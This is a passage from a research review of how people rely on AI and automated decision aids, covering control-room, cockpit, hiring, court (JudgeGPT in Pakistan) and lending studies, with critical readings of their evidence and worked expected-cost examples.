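On the hardest problem, the operator had fewer ways to check because the software that operators normally use to predict the effect of a failure could not produce a solution. He had only ACAT and the written procedures. He fixed the problem but trusted ACAT much less than the procedures. His lower trust isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because ACAT and the procedures did not give the same advice.

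His behaviour is hard to classify as under-reliance either. Many grid problems have several acceptable solutions, and rejecting a recommendation to cut off customers may have been good judgement. He had only one day of training and said he had not seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was. The evaluation is useful for finding faults in an early prototype, but one person's reactions are not enough to tell how grid operators in general respond to AI.

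### Students who knew less about the plant

The chemical plant experiment compared 23 participants who worked without AI support with 25 who had a system that identified faults and recommended what to do. Those with support responded faster and performed better in two of the three scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly in the third, which was more complicated.

The evidence that the system reduced workload is mixed, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that it did. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who had the system reported less frustration, and one statistical test suggested that their heart rates were lower, but another did not.

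The researchers also interrupted each scenario to ask participants about the plant. The group with support did worse on questions about monitoring it and intervening, but the two groups rated their own awareness similarly afterwards. If both results are right, the participants with support were less aware of what was happening in the plant and did not realise it.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that participants relied too much on the system, but they had little reason to distrust its advice. In two scenarios, the system's first suggestion did not solve the problem, but the system detected this and changed its recommendation, so the participants did not have to catch the mistake. Looking at fewer readings may be an efficient way to work with a system that corrects itself. The loss of awareness would matter if the system misdiagnosed a fault and kept recommending the wrong action.

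To find out, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a persistent misdiagnosis that other instruments contradict. They would also need experienced operators, who might keep track of the plant out of habit or recognise the fault before the software does.

### Showing operators several options

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool predicts up to 24 hours ahead which lines or transformers may overload. It proposes several ways to prevent the problem, with evidence for and against each, and the operator compares them and decides. Viebahn and colleagues say this approach uses operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

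The reasoning is plausible. Someone who sees a single recommendation may look only for reasons to accept it, while a choice between options encourages comparison. But a list can contain only bad options or leave out the best one. An operator might also just choose the first option, which would be much the same as following a single recommendation.

Viebahn and colleagues did not test whether the format improves reliance. They did not compare the tool with a version that gives a single recommendation, and they acknowledge that the test included no situations in which the AI gave a less than ideal solution. All eight operators completed a guided series of 11 steps, four of them without any help, which shows that they could use the tool but not whether they chose good options.

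Three operators also rated the tool, giving average scores of zero out of 100 for workload and 92 for usability. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done especially well in the guided exercise, so the other five might have been less enthusiastic. Two of the paper's five authors worked at TenneT, which may have made some operators reluctant to criticise the tool. Across all eight operators, trust in AI tools averaged a moderate 69 out of 100.

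The recordings contain one possible sign of reduced checking. Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they would open a diagram of the substation and see exactly which switches to change. Viebahn and colleagues explain that the operators already knew the switching actions, which may well be true given their experience. But the recordings would look the same if operators had become complacent and only assumed they knew the actions. Researchers could test for this by changing the proposed switching on a few occasions and seeing which operators noticed.

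The time available will probably affect how well such tools work. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed senior and regional operators at TenneT and designed a possible successor to GridOptions. In their design, operators planning a day ahead would explore several forecasts with the AI and could wait before committing to a plan. After a sudden equipment failure, they would narrow the problem, give the AI less than five minutes to calculate, and adopt a single plan as quickly as possible. Comparing options may therefore protect operators least in an emergency, because they have so little time to discover that the advice is wrong.

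## Experiments that vary accountability, feedback and expertise

Auditors who discount an AI valuation and students who follow a false cockpit message differ in their training, what they have at stake and how soon they learn of a mistake, so comparing the two groups can't show which difference matters. Some researchers have therefore changed one factor while keeping the task the same, or compared people with more and less experience on the same task. Few of their participants worked in law, finance or infrastructure, so applying the results to those fields involves some guesswork.

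### Accountability in the cockpit

Students seem to make fewer errors when they have to answer for the result. In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced automation bias by making some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the link Skitka found in the 1999 experiment between errors and shifting responsibility to the message panel.

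By contrast, the pilots in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues did not respond significantly to imposed accountability, possibly because they were already highly accountable in their jobs. In the earlier example of a tool that is right 95% of the time, checking is worthwhile once the person's own loss from a missed error exceeds about 67. If accountability adds 50 to that loss, a student's loss rises from 20 to 70 and checking becomes worthwhile, but for a pilot whose loss starts at 500, checking was already worthwhile. Pilots who answer to an airline and a regulator may also have given little attention to an experimenter's instruction.

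Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable anyway did better, but this was a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also described results for people who perceived themselves as accountable, so the same doubt applies.

Pilots were also likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any scheme that asks people to explain afterwards what they checked, because they may honestly report evidence that was not there.

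Both experiments most resemble control-room monitoring. Licensed operators work under heavy scrutiny, as pilots do, so an extra reminder may have little effect. The same could be true of a lawyer who signs a court filing. A junior document reviewer whose individual decisions nobody traces is more like the students and might respond more. These are guesses, since neither experiment included operators or lawyers.

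### Pressure to justify a valuation

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, studied the need to justify a figure to an outsider. They wanted to learn about managers, but their participants were 410 online workers who earned $1 each for about seven minutes' work.

Each participant imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photos, a description and the prices of comparable properties. Some did this to decide whether to sell, and others to report the value on a business loan application, where a loan officer might question it. They then saw an estimate from either a pricing algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their own. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates fell within $5,000 of the sale price. The table gives the average weight of advice.

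| Adviser and purpose | No accuracy rate given | Told the adviser was 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Human agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

People who saw no accuracy rate gave the algorithm considerably more weight when they had to report the value to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues, who had not predicted this, suggest that an algorithm looks objective, which helps when someone else will review the figure. In a follow-up with 101 online workers, 54% of those told to be objective chose the algorithm over the agent, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate. The difference was not statistically significant.

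The accuracy rate made loan applicants rely more on the human agent but not on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people under scrutiny notice the 10% of estimates that are wrong, and forgive a human for them more readily. Applicants' reliance on the algorithm was already 0.72, which may also have left less room for an increase, although there was still some room, since reliance on the agent was 0.79.

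The pressure in this experiment was mild. On a seven-point scale, loan applicants rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 and sellers rated it at 3.44. The advice was also always 6% below the participant's own first estimate, so it wasn't meaningfully right or wrong. The experiment can show that scrutiny changes how much weight people give an algorithm, but not whether scrutiny improves their judgement.

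The task most resembles finance work in which a manager values an asset for the company's accounts, but it is doubtful that the findings apply even there. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite accounting research in which people generally discounted algorithms, especially when the risk of inspection was high. An online worker may assume that a lender will accept a computer's estimate, while an auditor may expect an inspector to ask how the computer reached it.

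### Answering for outcomes, process or overrides

In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asks whether people judge more accurately when others scrutinise how they reached a decision or only how it turned out. Some organisations that use AI advice have a third form of accountability, in which they ask people to explain a decision only when it departs from the advice.

A reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong, and a wrong final decision costs her 100. Following the recommendation has an expected cost of 60 and overriding it has an expected cost of 40, so she overrides it. Two changes to what she answers for would reverse her choice:

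| What she answers for | Expected cost of following | Expected cost of overriding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 60 | 40 | Override |
| The outcome, and a justification for each override, which costs her 30 | 60 | 70 | Follow |
| The outcome, with half the blame if she followed the system | 30 | 40 | Follow |

If q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and k the cost of justifying an override, she overrides only when

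q > 1/2 + k/(2L)

With k at 30 and L at 100, she must be more than 65% sure that the system is wrong before she overrides it. Requiring people to justify overrides therefore discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. The requirement should help where most overrides are mistakes, as they may be in lending, and do harm where people are good at spotting the system's errors.

A reviewer who is accountable for how she reaches decisions has to show that she compared the advice with the evidence, and she is not penalised if a careful decision turns out badly. This gives her a reason to keep checking even when errors are so rare that she would otherwise stop. But she may favour checks that are easy to document, such as verifying the arithmetic in a valuation, over harder ones, such as verifying its inputs.

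People also adapt to what they think their audience wants. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which auditors who expected a review but did not know the reviewer's opinion justified their conclusions more thoroughly. In another study they cite, subordinates who knew their supervisor's view tended to supply evidence that agreed with it. If a law firm's partners have just bought an AI tool and clearly like it, making associates answer to them could increase over-reliance.

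### Seeing the aid fail

Experiencing an automation failure changes behaviour more than a warning does, but the effect can be narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

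The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group missed it, so experiencing one failure during the session reduced misses almost as much as the training had.

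For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed it. Those who had trained with missed alarms did no better than the others. They had learned to watch the plant when the aid gave no alarm, but not to question its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students saw wrong diagnoses in training instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but did not check more when there was no alarm.

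Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less beforehand. During the first nine faults, they had looked at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error. But a fifth of those who followed the diagnosis did so right after looking at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, used a similar simulation to test how failures and successes combine. The 88 engineering students practised for about four hours and had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

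| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Overall, a single early failure cut the share of students who made the error from 20% to 5%. A longer run of correct advice did not significantly change that share, which is surprising if people become complacent mainly through repeated success. But only 11 students made the error, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the longer run.

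Of the 11 students who made those mistakes, six had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had checked them, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Requiring reviewers to open the source document before they approve an AI summary could fail in the same way, because they might open it without reading it attentively.

Failure also affected the students' trust more than success did. Trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis, recovered slowly, and never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Yet the two groups differed only modestly in checking, at 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92%.

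Both experiments closely resemble fault diagnosis in a control room, although the participants were students with a few hours' training. It is unproven whether the lesson is equally specific in legal work. If it is, a lawyer who catches an AI tool inventing a case will look up later citations but may go on trusting its summaries of real cases. A training course would then need to include an example of each kind of failure.

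### When errors are rare or come to light late

The students learned about failures quickly. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, for example, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Professionals often wait much longer to learn of a failure, and if their tool is accurate, they may not encounter an error for some time.

Someone using a tool that is wrong in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of meeting no errors in the first 100. If her checks find only 60% of errors, she has a 55% chance of noticing none. A user who has noticed none is in practically the same position as the students who had seen no failure. A loan officer may decide hundreds of applications before hearing of the first default. Neither experiment delayed the feedback, so they can't show whether a failure has the same effect when the officer learns of it a year later and has forgotten the case.

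Feedback about errors can also make people rely too little on an algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people forecast the success of business-school applicants. After seeing mistakes, they abandoned an algorithm faster than they abandoned a human adviser, even though the algorithm's errors were smaller on average and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. If the same holds in lending, a few memorable defaults could lead loan officers to reject a scoring model that is still better than their own judgement.

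Feedback can affect reliance even when it is second-hand. In an audit experiment that Aghazadeh and colleagues also cite, auditors heard about a specialist's errors from others, and then discounted evidence more if it came from an AI system than if it came from a human. This is direct evidence from finance about how auditors weigh one source against another, but it doesn't show whether they became better at telling good AI evidence from bad.

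Publishing a tool's accuracy could help make up for missing feedback, but people may not use the number well. In a pilot study for the house-price experiment, participants gave the advice about the same weight whether they read that the adviser was 90% or 99% accurate. Under the checking rule, checking the 99% accurate adviser is worth a tenth as much, because its mistakes are a tenth as common. The participants may have understood both figures as "very accurate".

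### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, averaging about $40 an hour. Each judged 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

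Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and the instructions gave its accuracy. All recruiters learned whether their first 12 decisions were correct. They made the first four without AI and the next eight with it, if they had one. The analysis covers the following 32 decisions, which they made without feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table combines the averages for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of the differences.

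| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Recruiters spent much longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the 85% accurate one. Dell’Acqua concludes that good AI can make people less attentive, and that a firm may get better decisions by giving staff a worse tool. But the difference in correct decisions was well within the range of chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on the ten-point scale, which also reflects recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the better AI also spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, and how often recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly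 between the two AIs.

A larger problem is that the recruiters using the 85% accurate AI were right in only 74% of cases, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The earlier formulas for agreement and final accuracy imply that they accepted about 48% of its wrong recommendations and rejected about 22% of its right ones. Because right recommendations were far more common, they lost about 18 correct decisions per hundred by rejecting them and gained only about eight by catching the AI's mistakes.

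These rates are rough because they rely on adjusted averages and the AI's stated accuracy. For the weaker AI, the same calculation gives an over-reliance rate of only 5%, which seems implausibly low for people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The figures for the near-perfect AI are easier to interpret. Recruiters rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all those rejections were mistakes.

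Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model in which people make an effort less often when the AI is more accurate, as under the checking rule. They can then let more of its remaining errors through, so better AI can lead to worse decisions. The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, so distrusting the AI can never do harm. Dell'Acqua says he assumed this for simplicity, but it describes his recruiters poorly, because their own judgement was worse than the better AI's.

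The task resembles lending, where bank staff accept or reject applicants based on a file. But bank staff may also know the applicant or the local economy, while these recruiters had only a few facts about each person and had to judge a single skill. Their overrides might have been more useful with better information.

### What experience changes

Dell'Acqua also compared recruiters who said they had considerable experience in human resources with the rest. The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among experienced recruiters and 17 among the others. With the 75% accurate AI, experienced recruiters gained three points and the others almost nothing. This pattern suggests that experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement, which hurt them when the AI was nearly always right and helped them when it was not. However, neither difference is large compared with its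 margin of error, and the recruiters rated their own experience.

Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that national-security professionals discounted algorithmic advice when making forecasts. Financial analysts also make forecasts, but they usually get quicker and clearer feedback, which may make them better at judging when to trust a model. Experienced auditors discounted AI-based advice after writing about their weakest skills, which suggests that being reminded of their weaknesses may also lead experts to discount advice.

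Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from over-reliance. Experience gave radiologists some protection from wrong AI advice, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, but the spacecraft experiments suggest that practice with failures can reduce it.

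Experience therefore seems to increase under-reliance in some tasks and to reduce over-reliance when experts can judge a recommendation independently. It may not help when a control-room alarm does not sound, because there is no recommendation to disagree with.

Even where experience reduces over-reliance, it may not improve decisions. Suppose a model's ratings are right 90% of the time, and experienced loan officers are ten percentage points less likely than beginners to accept any rating, right or wrong. In every 100 cases, they would avoid one more of the model's mistakes but reject nine more of its correct ratings, so their accuracy would be eight percentage points lower. To benefit from experience, they would have to be at least nine times as likely to reject a wrong rating as a correct one.

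## Randomised trials in working courts and lenders

Researchers have also run randomised trials of AI advice with judges and lenders during their normal work, where a bad decision can put someone in jail or lose a company money. The researchers could usually measure overall results, such as how many cases a court resolved or how many borrowers defaulted, but not identify which advice was wrong. These trials are therefore better evidence on whether people and AI work well together than on how often people accept bad advice.

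### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had nearly 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could help. They built JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. JudgeGPT searches these for passages relevant to a judge's question and cites them in footnotes, which the judge can open to check the answer.

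The 1,559 participants worked in 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, all of which took a six-lecture course.

| Access to JudgeGPT | Subject of the course | Judges | Logins per judge by week 40 | Prompts per judge by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Using JudgeGPT | 1,197 | Nearly 60 | More than 200 |
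| Yes | Technology and law in general | 180 | About 20 | Fewer than 50 |
| No | Technology and law in general | 182 | – | – |

The course on JudgeGPT warned judges about invented citations and had them practise checking answers against the sources. Mehmood and colleagues say the course increased use fourfold. The gap over the whole study was wider, at 212 prompts for judges on the course and 25 for the others, but most judges on the course had received access five or eleven months earlier. Some of the extra use also came from homework that required AI.

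In a follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools those judges had found for themselves, rather than with no AI.

### The rise in resolved cases

Districts where more judges had taken the JudgeGPT course resolved more cases. By spring 2024, about 20% of judges in the median district had taken it. That share was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year (6.3% of the average district's total) than in a district where no judges had taken the course.

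Mehmood and colleagues based this estimate on changes in districts with different shares of judges on the first course, which ran in March and April 2024, and not on a comparison of the three groups. The court records end in December 2024, before the control group started its course in February 2025. Each district's share depended on how many judges had volunteered as well as on the random assignment, and courts with many keen volunteers might have been improving anyway. The researchers found little sign that districts with larger shares had been improving faster in earlier years, which makes this less likely.

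The size of the effect is harder to explain. An average district has about 20 judges, so training 20% of them means training about four. If only those four worked faster, each would have resolved about 450 extra cases a year, nearly a third more than the average judge's 1,430 or so, even though they typically opened JudgeGPT once or twice a week. The summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of judges trained, which should not exceed 1, so there may be an error in the table or the data. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts work faster, but the 6.3% figure needs confirmation from later records.

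### Why appeals are a weak measure of error

Mehmood and colleagues had no direct measure of whether faster decisions were more often wrong, so they looked at appeals to other judges within the trial-court system. About 19 in every 1,000 resolved cases led to such an appeal. At median exposure to the training, the appeal rate fell by less than 1%, and the fall was only marginally significant.

People appeal when they think they can win and can afford to try. If a judge relies on a misstated rule and neither side notices the mistake, the parties will appeal about as often as they would any other decision, so such errors won't change the appeal rate. Clearer writing could also hide an increase in errors. If clearer opinions persuaded a tenth of would-be appellants to accept defeat, the rate would fall from 19 to about 17 per 1,000, and two extra appeals per 1,000 caused by bad AI answers would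 bring it back to about 19. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they can take years.

The researchers also had an AI model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who took the JudgeGPT course and 42% for the control group, although one statistical test could not rule out zero effect. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs and agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the writing did not get worse. But the judges submitted the opinions as part of their course, so they may have picked their best work, and a well-written opinion can still apply the wrong law.

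### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

About 40% of a typical judge's conversations were open legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. Another 17% were requests to improve text the judge had written, and 15% were requests for new text. In about 18%, judges handed over a substantial part of the decision, such as the outcome or the reasoning, with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end.

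The JudgeGPT course led judges to use AI more for improving and summarising text and less for open questions. This should reduce the risk of over-reliance, because a judge can easily see whether an edited paragraph keeps its intended meaning, while checking a general statement of law takes research. The course may have helped mainly by steering judges away from answers that are hard to check, rather than by making them check more.

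Judges who took the course almost certainly still asked more open questions in total, because they used JudgeGPT much more. If 40% of their 200 prompts by week 40 were open questions, that would be 80, while judges on the general course sent fewer than 50 prompts of any kind. Judges can therefore get more wrong answers even when a smaller share of their questions is risky.

None of these measures shows whether judges accepted wrong answers. The researchers might be able to find out, because they have the chat logs and about 4,000 opinions. Independent lawyers could mark a sample of JudgeGPT's answers as right or wrong, then check how often the wrong ones reappeared in the judges' opinions, which would give an over-reliance rate from real cases.

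### Loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons

Lenders can eventually tell whether a decision was right, at least for the loans they approve. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu report a field experiment in which professional evaluators assessed loan applications. Each evaluator made an independent decision, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information about the applicant was available and whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

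The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that following the algorithm was usually sensible and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Showing the rationale did not substantially change how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. They were more likely to disagree, and to be right, when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the information it highlighted, such as a recommendation to approve a loan despite several missed payments.

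Decisions got worse when people overrode the algorithm too often. The invented figures below show how the number of overrides and their accuracy together affect decisions, for an algorithm that judges 900 of 1,000 applications correctly.

| | Overrides | Correct | Wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who always follow the algorithm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Evaluators who can't see the rationale | 40 | 20 | 20 | 90% |
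| Evaluators who can see it | 40 | 30 | 10 | 92% |
| Evaluators who override too often | 200 | 60 | 140 | 82% |

The evaluators in the last row catch the most errors, but they do the most damage.

*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, reports that the rationale increased the value of working together when evaluators had rich information about applicants and reduced it when they had little. An evaluator with only a few facts may have no independent way to test the algorithm's reasons and may find them convincing even when they are wrong.

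Lu says the improvement came mainly from rejecting fewer people who would have repaid, without significantly more bad approvals. Unlike staff in many workplaces, the evaluators recorded their own judgement before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. A bank that shows its staff the score first may not get the same result.

### A microlender with more data

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a trial with a large Asian company that makes very small loans. Staff added value to the AI's decisions only when they had both extensive information and explanations of its recommendations. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, an account by Lu's university, says the company operates in China and gives the default rates:

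| Who decided | Information on each applicant | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the company introduced AI | – | 12.8% |
| Staff without AI | About 70 items | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 items | 5.2% |
| Staff with AI and its explanations | About 70 items | 3.1% |

The smaller set of information had 12 standard items, such as income and payment history. The larger set added details that loan officers rarely see, including online shopping, phone use, and visits to places such as malls and hospitals. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted staff to reconsider cases actively. Staff connected the new details with facts they had overlooked, which sometimes led them to notice the AI's mistakes.

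One of those mistakes favoured men. The AI treated spending on online games as an important sign of creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play. Staff who saw the explanations tended to reduce this bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, bank and human-resources staff with a biased AI made more discriminatory choices, even though they could see its separate grades for gender and nationality. The loan staff may have done better because they had dozens of other facts to help them judge whether gaming mattered for a particular applicant.

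A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so a lower rate does not by itself prove better judgement. Suppose the AI approves 500 applicants, of whom 26 (5.2%) would default. If staff then reject 50 of them, including 12 who would have defaulted, the rate falls to 14 in 450, or 3.1%, but the lender turns away 38 people who would have repaid. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate, so greater caution probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

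Lu and Zhang worked on both loan experiments, so the two support each other less than independent studies would. Their results also differ somewhat, since evaluators in the experiment with Wang improved on the algorithm overall, while the microlender's staff did so only under one combination of conditions. Lenders can't assume that adding only data or only explanations will make human review worthwhile.

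### Keeping people's effort up

Lu's research summary describes two more field experiments, with different co-authors, on whether people stop thinking for themselves when they have AI. In one, the researchers told loan evaluators that the main authority over a decision was theirs and that the AI was there to assist. These evaluators processed information more deeply, used the AI's advice more selectively and felt more personally responsible. Lu reports that decision quality did not suffer, which is a weaker result than an improvement. The change in behaviour fits the earlier finding that pilots who felt accountable checked more, but here the researchers created the feeling rather than only observing who had it.

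The other experiment tested an AI that gave purchasing recommendations at a Chinese environmental technology company. When buyers saw the recommendations, they put in less effort and relied too much on the AI, and costs rose. When only their managers saw them, the buyers worked harder, partly because they felt they were competing with the AI and partly because managers could use it to monitor them.

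This is the clearest sign of harmful over-reliance in any of these field trials. It also suggests a way to use AI advice to check people's work, instead of asking people to check the AI. But managers may trust the AI too much. A buyer who knows that a supplier is unreliable could struggle to defend a higher price against a confident AI recommendation.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit score

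Companies that let customers pay later are also lenders, and many use outside credit scores to decide how much credit to give. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, which uses a neural network to score borrowers and recommend a credit limit. They randomly gave about half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other lenders saw only the recommendation, although some could still depart from it within their employers' rules.

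Over the next three months, lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the other lenders. Their borrowers' later payments and credit scores also improved more. But the improvement in credit risk was limited to private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. Human adjustments made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media.

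Suppliers may visit a customer's premises or notice that its orders have slowed, while a model has little information about a company that publishes nothing. Someone with such additional facts can correct the model by overriding it, but someone who merely weighs the same facts differently may do no better than the model.

The slider led to riskier lending when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Those suppliers received more orders afterwards, so they may have knowingly accepted the risk to win business. A bank that counted every default after an override as a mistake would misread such decisions. The trial is limited because later credit scores come from the same model, which makes them a partly circular test of human judgement, and because three months is a short time to judge credit risk. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

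### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank to advise on investing in personal loans. Each banker assessed ten of 24 past loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers received €10 for each correct recommendation out of two chosen at random. All of them saw the AI's estimates, so this stage was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial.

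The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of advice. However, because the study included so few bankers, its results are compatible with anything from a loss in accuracy of about eight points to a gain of about two.

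The final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Since the only options were to invest or not, the bankers must have corrected the AI in about 13.5% of cases and introduced an error in about 16.5%. If the AI was right about 70% of the time, as it was on the ten loans the bank later showed customers, the over-reliance rate was about 55% and the under-reliance rate about 24%. Departing from the AI at random in 30% of cases would give rates of 70% and 30%, so the bankers were only somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad. These rates are rough, and the bankers saw only the AI's risk estimates, not its recommendations, so some may not have known they were disagreeing with it.

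Yang and colleagues then randomly assigned bank customers to receive advice from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second, but the label mentioned only the banker. Customers followed advice more closely when they knew a banker was involved, especially on riskier loans. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference.

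The AI's advice and the joint advice were each right on seven of the ten loans, so the banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that customers were persuaded mainly by their emotional trust in people. This trust helped them earn more here, but it would do harm if a banker passed on bad AI advice, because customers might assume the banker had checked it.

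### What a needless override can cost

A trial at a large US car lender gives a rough idea of how much worse results can be when people replace a good algorithm's decisions with their own. The lender randomly assigned about two million loan applications to either human underwriters or a fully automated system, and about 140,000 became loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the automated loans were 10.2% more profitable and had 6.8% fewer defaults. In absolute terms, according to their 2021 slides, profits were about 29.1% instead of 26.4%, and the default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower.

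If those profits are a share of the amount lent, replacing the system's decision with a typical underwriter's would cost about $270 on a $10,000 loan. This only indirectly indicates what an override would cost, because the underwriters worked without the system's advice and handled every kind of application. Staff who can override an algorithm choose when to do so, and they may choose cases where they know something useful, as with Credit2B's most obscure borrowers, or cases where they are most likely to be wrong.

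The underwriters matched the system on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse on risky and complicated ones. That seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that human judgement helps with borrowers who are hard to assess. The explanation may be that human judgement helps in difficult cases only when the person has relevant information that the model lacks. Suppliers deal with their customers directly, whereas the car lender bought loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, so its underwriters probably knew little beyond the application.

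Underwriters probably made some of their bad loans knowingly, to win business. The lender charged risky borrowers more and required special approval if they borrowed over 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved an unusual number of risky loans just below that limit, where they could offer a lower rate and beat competing lenders. After three years, automated loans in this range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. An underwriter trying to win business may make such a loan even if she knows the algorithm would reject it or charge more.

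### Refused applicants and planted errors

Field trials avoid the main weakness of the bank experiment in which staff chose between people who had played a money game. Real loan officers know their market, use real credit files and may have to explain a loss to their employer. But a real lender learns about only half of the possible outcomes:

| AI's advice | Officer's decision | Can the lender learn whether the decision was right? |
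|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes, when the borrower repays or defaults |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes, when the borrower repays or defaults |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

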